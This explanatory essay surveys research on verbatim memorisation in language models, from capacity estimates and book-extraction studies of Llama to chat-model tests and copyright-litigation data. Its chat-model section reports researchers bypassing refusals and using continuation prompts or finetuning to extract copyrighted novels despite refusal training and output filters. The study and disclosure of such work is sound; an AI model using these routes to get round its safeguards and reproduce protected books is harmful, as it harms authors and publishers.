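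These results are compatible because Eichin and colleagues started from text that the finished model could recite, which excludes text that it learned early and then forgot. Their results show that the model often memorised the text it retained early in training, while the *Hubble* results show that models also forget much of what they memorise early.

Eichin and colleagues also suggest why repetition matters so much. An adjustment that suits one text can make the model better or worse at predicting others. Adjustments for other training data tended to make the model worse at predicting memorised sequences with more than five copies. The damage was concentrated in the lower layers, which process the text first. Without further copies to repair it, the model would gradually forget these sequences. Memorised sequences with five copies or fewer were largely unaffected by the rest of training,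 so they needed no such repair.

On this account, later copies of a famous passage mostly maintain what earlier copies stored. Other training data did less damage to stored passages in larger models, which may be one reason they memorise more. The researchers could not observe every training step, so they simulated steps from saved versions of the models. They examined only 32 sequences of each kind for each model.

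To test whether they had found the parameters that mattered, the researchers set far less than 1 per cent of Pythia 1B's parameters to zero. The model stopped reciting the sampled sequences, but its predictions for other text barely changed. A small number of parameters can be essential to recall, even though memorised text is stored across many parts of the model.

### How much a model can hold

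A language model can store only a limited amount of information, even if it forgets nothing. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit in bits, the units of computer storage, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). A compression program can use a language model's predictions to shorten a text, and better predictions make the result shorter. If the model gives a text probability p, the compressed text takes about −log₂ p bits. The amount memorised is the number of bits saved beyond what general knowledge of the language would save.

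The researchers trained small models on random tokens, which have no patterns that could help a model predict them, to remove general knowledge from the calculation. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gave a whole sequence a probability of 1 in 16, a compression program using the model would need only 4 more bits to specify it, and the model would have memorised the other 700.

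As the researchers added more sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter took up 16 bits of storage, so most of that storage did not hold memorised sequences. Doubling the storage to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Applied to a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the amount used for Llama 3, this gives:

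70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

That is about one bit for every 60 tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that has already learned English needs another 3 bits per token to store the exact wording of a passage. Its entire capacity would then hold 84 billion tokens, or 0.56 per cent of its training data, with no room left for facts or grammar.

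*The Great Gatsby* has roughly 65,000 tokens, which at 3 bits each would take about 200,000 bits, less than a millionth of the model's total capacity. A model has room for thousands of complete novels, though it can't store most of its training text.

These estimates extrapolate a long way, because the largest model in the random-token experiment had 20 million parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model has 3,500 times as many. Other studies also give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure coming from tests on invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for one adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a trained model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for another set of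 small models, using a method like that of Morris and colleagues.

The choice of estimate changes the total considerably, but even the highest leaves room for well under 1 per cent of the training text:

| Bits per parameter | Capacity at 70 billion parameters | Bits per training token | Share of training text that fits, at 3 bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 252 billion bits | 0.017 | 0.56% |
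| 2 | 140 billion bits | 0.009 | 0.31% |
| 0.78 | 55 billion bits | 0.004 | 0.12% |

Real training may also use less of this capacity for exact text. The small models trained on their random sequences many times, whereas a commercial model may train on an ordinary web page only once or a few times. Even in the experiment, a model given the largest set of sequences had filled only a little over half of its capacity when training stopped.

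Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the collection was small enough, the models could complete every passage from a 32-token prompt. As the collection grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. At that point, successful completions were good guesses rather than evidence of memorisation. These models were also small, but the result suggests that a passage that appears only once in a very large collection is unlikely to be recoverable word for word.

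### Why a few copies are sometimes enough

Some passages are exceptions. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied a public list of all the sequences from the Pile that Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They sorted these sequences into three groups:

- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six copies, such as software licences, Bible quotations and standard text from web pages.
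- **Reconstruction** covers predictable patterns, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers. A model that has learned the pattern can continue such a sequence even if it never saw that particular one.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, meaning sequences with few copies and no simple pattern. The model cannot work these out from a rule, so their wording must come from what it has stored.

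Recitation accounted for most of the memorised sequences at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 per cent of memorised sequences in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.34 per cent in the model with 12 billion. The total number of memorised sequences also rose with size, so the number of recollected sequences grew even faster than their share. Reconstruction hardly increased, since even the smallest model could continue a simple pattern. Extra parameters therefore seem to help most with memorising rare text.

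But "rare" here means rare in that exact form. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious text, which usually exists in many similar versions. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had stored small differences between translations of scripture or in the numbering of legal texts. The work of Shilov and colleagues is consistent with this, since a Bible verse in an unusual translation can have thousands of near-copies that reinforce most of its wording.

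The 11.34 per cent figure is a share of the sequences the model had memorised, not of all the rare text in its training data, so we can infer little from it about how well a 12-billion-parameter model would recall a blog post. A post about somebody's holiday has no near-copies to reinforce it. It may also contain unusual names, and Prashanth and colleagues found that rare tokens made recollection less likely.

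### Whether larger models memorise more

Within a family of models trained on the same data, larger models memorise more on average. This holds for GPT-Neo, T5, Pythia and the *Hubble* models. Size is a poor predictor of memorisation across different families, as results for OPT showed, because their training data can differ in contents and preparation.

A smaller model may recall a novel better than a larger one if its training data contained more copies of that novel, or if more of them came late in training. Training the larger model on much more data could also weaken its recall by making the novel a smaller share of the total.

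Developers' own measurements also show that model size alone doesn't determine how much is memorised. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports memorisation rates of around 1 per cent for Google's PaLM and MADLAD-400 models in tests with prompts of about 50 tokens. *Gemma* (2024) reports a rate comparable to PaLM's for the first of Google's later, open Gemma models. Its developers used the standard 50-token test on 10,000 documents from each part of the training data.

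Later versions reproduced less, although the largest of them had about four times as many parameters as the largest first-generation model. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the second generation's rate, even counting matches that differed in up to 10 per cent of the text, was lower than the first generation's rate of exact matches. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports another large fall.

Part of the fall may reflect a change from exact to slightly inexact recall. For the first Gemma, a test that allowed small differences found about 1.5 times as many passages as an exact-match test. For Gemma 3, it found about 24 times as many.

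These rates are also averages across the training data, so, like the Books3 figure, they don't show whether a model can recite a particular novel.

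## Which books open-weight models have memorised

Researchers have to test books one at a time to find out which ones a model can recite. Cooper and colleagues did this for 200 titles from Books3 and 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments. In their standard test, with 50-token prompts and a threshold of 0.1 per cent, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The big exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. It had memorised several books almost completely.

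The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 themselves. They started with *The Great Gatsby* and books by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about Llama's training data. They then added popular novels, academic books they liked and a few public-domain works. After they saw that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some very popular books, they added more bestsellers. The sample therefore has a much higher proportion of famous books than Books3 does, and the share of memorised books in it is weak evidence about the whole collection.

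Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate of about 0.6 per cent for random passages gives a better idea of the share of books it has memorised. If all the passages it reproduced came from books it had memorised in full, there would be roughly 1,200 such books in Books3. This estimate is rough because some passages fail the extraction test even in books the model has memorised almost entirely. The true number is probably well below 1,200, since many of the passages must come from copyright notices, famous quotations and partly memorised books.

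Of the 14 models, ten were trained on Books3: Pythia 12B and nine versions of Llama. The developers of DeepSeek v1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B have not disclosed whether they used it. The remaining model, Phi 4, served as a control. All 14 came out in 2023 or 2024, so the results don't show how much newer open-weight models have memorised.

### Entire novels, fragments and copyright notices

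Coverage for Llama 3.1 70B ranges from almost a whole book to almost nothing:

| Book | Half of the sample | Coverage with 50-token prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Chosen | About 96% |
| *1984* | Chosen | Nearly all of the novel |
| *The Alchemist* | Random | About 49% |
| *Beloved* | Chosen | About 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Chosen | Under 0.4% |
| *M. Butterfly* | Chosen | Little beyond the copyright notice |
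| *The Third Man* | Random | Little beyond the copyright notice |

The model also appears to have memorised all of *The Great Gatsby*, *The Hobbit*, the second Harry Potter novel and James Joyce's *Ulysses*. *Ulysses* is perhaps the most surprising, because its prose is too unpredictable for any model to reproduce by guessing. But free copies are easy to find online, so the training data may well have contained many of them.

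The extractable passages in Toni Morrison's *Beloved* are scattered, with long gaps between them. Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and Albert Camus's *The Myth of Sisyphus* gave similar results. Cooper and colleagues group Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* with the heavily memorised books, although half of it is missing. *The Alchemist* was in the randomly chosen half of the sample, so heavy memorisation is not confined to books where the researchers expected it.

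For both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2 per cent, and even that can overstate how much of the author's own text a model has memorised. R. L. Stine's *Zombie Halloween* had coverage of between 0.25 and 1.44 per cent in all 14 models, although the largest has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. If the models had memorised parts of the story, coverage should have been noticeably higher in the larger ones, so the memorised passages are more likely to be boilerplate.

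Popularity clearly helps, but it doesn't fully explain which books models memorise. Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, for instance, is fairly well known. Mark Lemley, a law professor who worked on the study, commented on an early version of it in Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*. "Some popular books have this result and not others," he said, and he could find no clear explanation.

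Llama 3.1 70B memorised a good deal of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but the amount varied across his books. Coates is one of the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Most of the other plaintiffs' books were closer to *M. Butterfly*, including *Sandman Slim* by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because a court would have to examine each book and model separately.

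### What longer prompts bring out

The figure of 12.5 per cent for *Beloved* depends heavily on the length of the prompt. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of the novel instead of 50, coverage rose to nearly 80 per cent. The model had stored most of the wording, but a 50-token prompt was too short for it to reproduce that much.

A modest improvement in the model's predictions can produce such a jump, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Suppose a model given a short prompt assigns each correct token a probability of 80 per cent. Its chance of getting 50 in a row is then about 0.0014 per cent, far too low to pass the test. If a longer prompt raises the probability of each token to 88 per cent, that chance rises more than a hundredfold, to about 0.17 per cent, which is high enough to pass.

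Better guessing can't explain the result, since the figure for the 2025 novel used as a control stayed at zero even with 800-token prompts. But 800 tokens is roughly two pages of a novel, so the 80 per cent figure shows how much of *Beloved* is in the parameters, not how much a reader without a copy could extract.

Some passages did not appear at any prompt length the researchers tried. They tested six lengths, from 25 to 800 tokens, on four of the books. They did not test more books because the longest prompts took about 13 hours for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, compared with an hour and a half for the standard test. Only the Harry Potter novel appears to be extractable in full. Longer prompts extracted only a little more of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, which the model had barely memorised. They extracted most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the model reproduced little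 of one stretch of about 45,000 characters at any length. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not reproduce most of that book.

The simplest explanation is that the model never memorised these passages, in which case no prompt could recover them. The test can also create gaps because it counts only the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step. If a single token of the real text falls outside those 40, the whole passage gets a probability of zero. Small differences between editions can cause this, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 45,000 characters.

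The book's history may offer a better explanation. *We Were Eight Years in Power* reprints essays that first appeared in *The Atlantic*, with new writing between them. The essays probably had more copies online than the new material, which would help explain why the book contains long memorised stretches and long gaps. Cooper and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Prompt length can affect measured memorisation more than the threshold does. With 50-token prompts but the far lower thresholds of *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*. Raising each threshold 100,000-fold reduced these figures only to 28.4 and 46.4 per cent. Longer prompts elicited more of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, even with a threshold at least 18 orders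 of magnitude higher.

### Newer Llamas and other developers' models

Within the same size class, newer versions of Llama usually memorised more of a given book than older ones. The difference is greatest for popular books. This table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel three models could reproduce, depending on how likely each passage had to be:

| Model | At least a 1% chance | At least a 10% chance | At least a 50% chance |
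| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B (2023) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on the novel. At the strictest threshold, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost ten times as much of it as Llama 1 65B, a model of nearly the same size. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* hardly differed between the two. At the 1 per cent threshold, it was 0.27 per cent for Llama 1 65B and 0.38 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Pythia 12B's coverage was 0.34 per cent, so neither Llama model seems to have learned much of *Sandman Slim* itself.

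Memorisation of an individual book can grow steeply with model size. Cooper and colleagues tested near-verbatim recall of *The Great Gatsby* in three sizes of Llama 2, allowing up to five edits in each 50-token passage. The 7-billion-parameter model could reproduce 240 passages, the 13-billion-parameter model 535, and the 70-billion-parameter model 4,324, about 18 times as many as the smallest.

A larger model could exactly reproduce many of the passages that smaller models could reproduce only with small errors. But the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, could also reproduce many passages that the smaller ones could not, usually with small errors. For these passages, the exact wording typically accounted for just 13 per cent of the total probability, and close variants made up the rest.

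Other developers' models memorised less than Llamas of similar size. With 50-token prompts, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek v1 67B. All three have around 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. Gemma 2 27B also memorised less than the large Llamas, but some of that difference may come from its smaller size.

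These three models may have scored lower on some titles because their developers never trained them on those books. But Cooper and colleagues found strong evidence that developers whose models memorised different amounts of Harry Potter had all trained on the entire novel. In that case, the gap came from how the developers prepared the data or trained the models.

### Which training choices could explain the gap

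Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 1 65B on 1.4 trillion. Understanding AI suggests that this is part of the reason the newer model memorised more. But more data on its own should have reduced memorisation, as it did in the *Hubble* experiments, so Meta must have changed something else as well for the newer model to memorise more of Harry Potter.

Meta may have gone through Books3 several times because it could not find 15 trillion different tokens. That alone would not explain the difference between the books, because it would have multiplied the copies of *Sandman Slim* by as much as those of Harry Potter, and coverage of *Sandman Slim* stayed close to zero. Repeated training could still be part of the explanation if other sources had already brought the popular books much closer to the threshold.

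Those other sources could include more copies of the books themselves. Cooper and colleagues note that Llama 3's training data included books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large online library of pirated books. If popular titles are more likely to appear there in several editions, this data would have especially strengthened the model's memory of them. The larger web collection may also have contained more pirated copies of famous novels. Both explanations fit the pattern, but nobody outside Meta can check them without knowing how many copies the final training data contained.

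Another possible source is text about the books, such as reviews, school essays and fan forums. Harry Potter has far more of this than *Sandman Slim*, but Lemley points out that people tend to quote the same few passages, so most of the novel would not appear there. A reader who commented on the article suggested an exception, which is fan fiction that reprints a novel's full text and inserts remarks by characters who are watching the story. If the training data included enough of these stories, they could have acted as extra copies of the whole book.

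Meta may also have changed how it trained the model, for instance by placing books later in training or removing duplicates less thoroughly. Understanding AI asked Meta for an explanation but had not heard back when it published the article.

The same uncertainty applies to the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models. Their developers may have used fewer copies of popular books, removed duplicates more carefully or placed books earlier in training. The coverage figures show that developers' choices make a large difference, but not which choices matter most. To find that out, someone would have to train models that differ in only one choice at a time.

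### Quoted passages and whole books

A model can memorise a book's most quoted lines without training on the book itself. The seven largest models in the study, from four developers, all memorised passages in the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, around 170,000 and 480,000 characters from the start. These parts contain some of her most quoted lines, including one that begins "in this here place, we flesh". The researchers found many copies of the lines online, including on Goodreads, a website where readers share quotations.

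The fact that all seven models reproduce these lines is therefore weak evidence that every developer used the novel. The models must have trained on the lines, but the lines could have come from anywhere, so Cooper and colleagues limit their claims about models with undisclosed training data to the passages they extracted. They are just as cautious about the "careless people" sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama certainly trained on a copy of the novel, but the sentence also appears in countless blogs and essays, and the test can't show which copies the model learned it from.

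The positions of the extractable passages are better evidence of how a model learned a book than their number. If a model learned the book from quotations, its extractable passages should form small clusters around famous lines, while a model that learned the full text should also be able to continue the parts that nobody quotes, such as descriptions of a character walking from one room to another. Llama 3.1 70B can do this almost everywhere in *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Few people quote these books from beginning to end, so the training data almost certainly contained the full text, probably many times over.

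*Beloved* falls somewhere in between. Books3 contains the whole novel, and Llama 3.1 70B evidently memorised much of it. With 800-token prompts, the model reproduces four-fifths of the text, too much for it to have learned the novel mainly from quotations. With 50-token prompts, most of what it reproduces looks like scattered fragments, because only the most copied passages are easy to extract with a short prompt.

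### Which poems models can recite

Websites and anthologies often print short poems in full, so a quoted passage may be the whole work. Early research suggests that ChatGPT is more likely to have memorised canonical poems. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) reports that D'Souza and Mimno (2023) found inclusion in the 1983 *Norton Anthology* to be the factor most closely linked to whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem. The anthology's editors choose poems that teachers already assign and other books already reprint, so ChatGPT may have memorised them from other copies.

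In earlier work, Walsh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41 per cent of a sample of poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. Both sites favour prestigious poets, so the share for published poetry in general would be lower. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

*GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested seven chat models released in 2025, with web search turned off. Each model received a poet's name and a line of verse, and had to supply the next line. The lines came from Shakespeare's sonnets and from the ghazals of Hafez and Saadi, classical Persian poets whom Iranians often quote in conversation. (A ghazal is a poem of couplets that share a metre and rhyme scheme.) An answer counted as correct if its errors amounted to no more than a fifth of the line's characters.

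| Model | Shakespeare | Hafez | Saadi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3% | 3.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 44.5% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% | 0.7% | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0% | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6% | 0.2% | Not tested |

The DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma models are open-weight. DeepSeek's two newer models did far better on Shakespeare than Llama 4 Scout, although an earlier DeepSeek model had memorised much less of *The Alchemist* than Llama 3.1 70B. The two comparisons used different texts and tests, and the newer DeepSeek models are much larger than the old one. Still, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a developer's models will always memorise a lot or always memorise a little.

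A line of verse is also much shorter than a 50-token passage, so these percentages are not comparable with coverage of a novel. Suppose a model has a 92.6 per cent chance of getting each line right, as GPT-5.2 did for Shakespeare, and that the lines are independent. Given the first line of a sonnet, it would get all 13 remaining lines right about 37 per cent of the time. The real figure could well be higher, because mistakes probably cluster in the less famous sonnets.

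GPT-5.2 recalled 17 times as many lines by Hafez as by Saadi, though both are famous poets who wrote ghazals in Persian. General skill in Persian can't explain this gap, which is more surprising than the gap between English and Persian. The training data may contain more copies of Hafez's poems, but Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh could not check because OpenAI has not published that data.

GPT-5.2 did much better when it could choose from three lines instead of writing its own, picking the correct one 85.5 per cent of the time for Saadi and 92.9 per cent for Hafez. The wrong options were by the same poet and in the same metre, so the model could not rule them out on rhythm alone. The high scores do not prove that it had stored the correct lines word for word, because it could also have chosen them because they fit better in meaning or style. Other models chose correctly for Hafez 46 to 66 per cent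 of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

Extra information about the missing line did not always help the models write it. When GPT-5.2 also received a prose explanation of a Hafez couplet, its score rose from 44.5 to 51.6 per cent. With a paraphrase of that explanation instead, the score was still 44.5 per cent, so the benefit probably came from words the explanation shared with the poem. When the model received every word of the missing line in scrambled order, its score dropped to 23.1 per cent. The scrambled words contained far more information about the answer than the previous line did, but they seem to have interfered with recall.

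Researchers have also tested proverbs, which are even shorter and more often repeated. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh cite work on Arabic proverbs by Attia and colleagues (2026) and on Italian ones by Mensa and colleagues (2025). The Italian study's title, *Easy to complete, hard to choose*, suggests that completing a proverb was easier for models than recognising the right one, the reverse of the result for Persian poetry.

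Chat training may account for some of the low scores on Shakespeare. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh compared two small chat models with their base versions. The base version of Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6 per cent of the lines, and the chat version 4.6 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 8.3 and 2.0 per cent. The base models received only the poet's name and the line, while the chat models also received an instruction, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap. Even so, a chat model may have more of a sonnet in its parameters than it reproduces when asked.

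## What chat models reproduce when asked

A chat model may refuse to recite a text, and a commercial product may also run software that checks an answer before the user sees it. A test therefore measures the text that reaches the user, which can be much less than what is stored in the model's parameters.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven, including *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *Beloved* and two Harry Potter novels, are under copyright in the United States. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary books.

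The researchers gave each model the start of a book's opening passage, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. They went on only if the reply reproduced at least 60 per cent of the rest of that passage in one unbroken run. They then kept asking for more until they received a refusal or a statement that the book had ended, or reached a limit on requests. They supplied no more of the book, so the model had to continue from its own earlier output. In the 50-token test, by contrast, the tester supplies fresh text from the book for every passage.

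Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, and the researchers bypassed their refusals. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel, where nv-recall is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks:

| Model | nv-recall | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
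| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

At 300 words to a page, Gemini's longest block would fill about 30 pages. In earlier research on ChatGPT 3.5, the longest exact string was just over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32 per cent of three more books. But most runs produced 10 per cent of a book or less. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan.

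The longest blocks from three other books show how unusual Harry Potter is:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 words | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 words | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 words | 138 | 836 | 0 |

I would have expected *Frankenstein* to do better, since anyone may legally copy it and free editions are all over the web.

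 Gemini and Grok nonetheless lost the thread within a page or two.

Even the best runs did not produce clean copies. Claude's version of *Gatsby* scored 97.5 per cent but also repeated long stretches of the novel. Extracting Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120, far more than a paperback.

### Why the scores do not rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues warn against concluding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorises more than the other models, or that GPT-4.1 is the safest. They tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the single run that extracted the most. Different settings gave very different results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same Harry Potter novel. A fair ranking would need many more books and the same conditions for every model.

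GPT-4.1's score of 4.0 per cent reflects where the model stopped, and it may have stored much more of the book. It reproduced about 3,200 words of Harry Potter, wrote "That is the end of Chapter One" and then refused to continue. The researchers extracted more from GPT-4.1 in a more intensive test that supplied more of each book's text. Grok 3 also broke off partway through *1984*, with an offer to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material".

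The researchers told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Hiding stored text without erasing it

Next-token training itself encourages memorisation. The training objective made OpenAI's models "want to regurgitate" their training text, according to a company presentation quoted in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which a group of authors filed in their copyright case against OpenAI.

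In its brief in the same case, OpenAI (2026) describes four kinds of countermeasure. Two limit what the model stores. The company removes duplicates, including near-copies and passages that book reviews often quote. It also adjusts the training process, for example by not reusing an excerpt until the model has been through the whole training set. The other two, refusal training and an output filter, deal with text the model has stored anyway.

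Refusal training uses examples that pair requests for copyrighted text with replies that decline. It adjusts the model's parameters until a refusal is the most probable way to begin answering such a request. Once a reply begins with an apology, the most probable next words are the rest of the apology. The model can learn to refuse in this way without losing the connection between one sentence of a novel and the next.

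*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book a chat model reproduces. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write passages from 81 copyrighted books, giving it a plot summary of each passage but none of the text, and collected 100 attempts per passage. They counted every word of the book that fell within a matching run of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the prompt. On average, this covered about 7 per cent of a book, and no exact run was longer than 26 words. A five-word match is weak evidence of recall, since a phrase like "at the end of the" could turn up in any novel.

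Results for Llama 3.1 405B suggest that GPT-4o may have stored more text than that evidence indicates. Meta released both a base version and a chat version of Llama, so the researchers could test the same books before and after chat training. The base model's coverage reached 92 per cent, with exact runs of up to 2,680 words, while the chat model's coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. Further training that did not include the tested books could restore much of the recall, both in Llama and in commercial models. Since the models could not have learned the books from that training, the wording must still have been in their parameters.

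An output filter doesn't change a model's parameters, so if OpenAI switched off its filter, users would see the text it now blocks. The filter checks text as the model generates it. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training data would take too long, so OpenAI ran tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to reproduce and recorded them in a Bloom filter. This compact table can show that a sequence is definitely not on the list, or that it probably is, without storing the text itself.

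A blocked answer can be evidence of recall. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with a notice giving the title of a book, such as *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, and the position of the matching text. The filter could only have found a match if the model had produced some of the book's wording. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves Gemini. Google must at least keep a detailed index of them, though the index need not be a readable copy.

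### The same passages in different companies' models

Once their recall had returned, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 turned out to have memorised much the same text. If one model reproduced a large share of a book, the others usually did too (the correlation between each pair of models was at least 0.90). They also tended to reproduce the same words within a book. Two sets of attempts by the same model never match perfectly, so Liu and colleagues treated each model's agreement with itself as the maximum to expect. Agreement between different models reached 90 to 97 per cent of that maximum.

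Part of the gap between 4.0 and 95.8 per cent in the Harry Potter scores could therefore come from differences in what the models would output, rather than in what they had stored. The evidence for this is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not test Claude, Grok or GPT-4.1. The tests of open-weight models also showed that models differ in how much they store.

The most likely reason for the agreement is that the companies trained on many of the same texts. Books with more ratings on Goodreads also tended to have higher coverage (a rank correlation of 0.70), which fits with popular books having more copies online.

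To find out whether the models could have learned the text from ordinary web pages, the researchers searched two large web collections, totalling about 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages extracted from each book. About 61 per cent of the passages had no exact match, and the figure was about 90 per cent for passages of more than 150 words. Since 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, Liu and colleagues take this as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies.

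The evidence is weaker than the 90 per cent figure suggests. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13 per cent of the longest passages were still missing, so most of them were on the web in slightly different form. A web collection can also include whole pirated books. OpenAI states in its brief that it did not train GPT-4o on its Library Genesis downloads, but also that websites it used for later models contain some or all of the authors' books, or portions of them. The models were probably trained on the full text of many of these books, but the search cannot show where the copies came from.

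The models often answered a plot summary with exact text from a different part of the same book. For GPT-4o, 39.9 per cent of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from the wrong part of the book. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different summaries. The wrong passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning, so the summary seems to have led the model to related text, but not always to the passage it described.

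### How often ChatGPT users receive copied text

Few people using chat models try to extract a novel. Evidence about everyday use has come from lawsuits against OpenAI by the *New York Times*, other news publishers and a group of authors. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the litigation. The models at issue range from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o mini (2024).

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the results for news articles, and the company's brief in the authors' case gives those for books:

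| Who searched | Text they looked for | Conversations | Cases found | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side | Books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 per cent, and the longest exact matches were 29 and 43 words. The book matches were mostly 32 words or fewer, with two longer ones of 67 and 122 words. OpenAI concludes that regurgitation is extremely rare and that people do not use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles.

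The second part of that conclusion largely explains the first. The rate covers conversations about all kinds of subjects, such as recipes and homework, and most of them would give the model no reason to quote a newspaper, so it can't show what happens when somebody asks for an article. Even at 0.00012 per cent, 10 billion conversations would still include about 12,000 cases.

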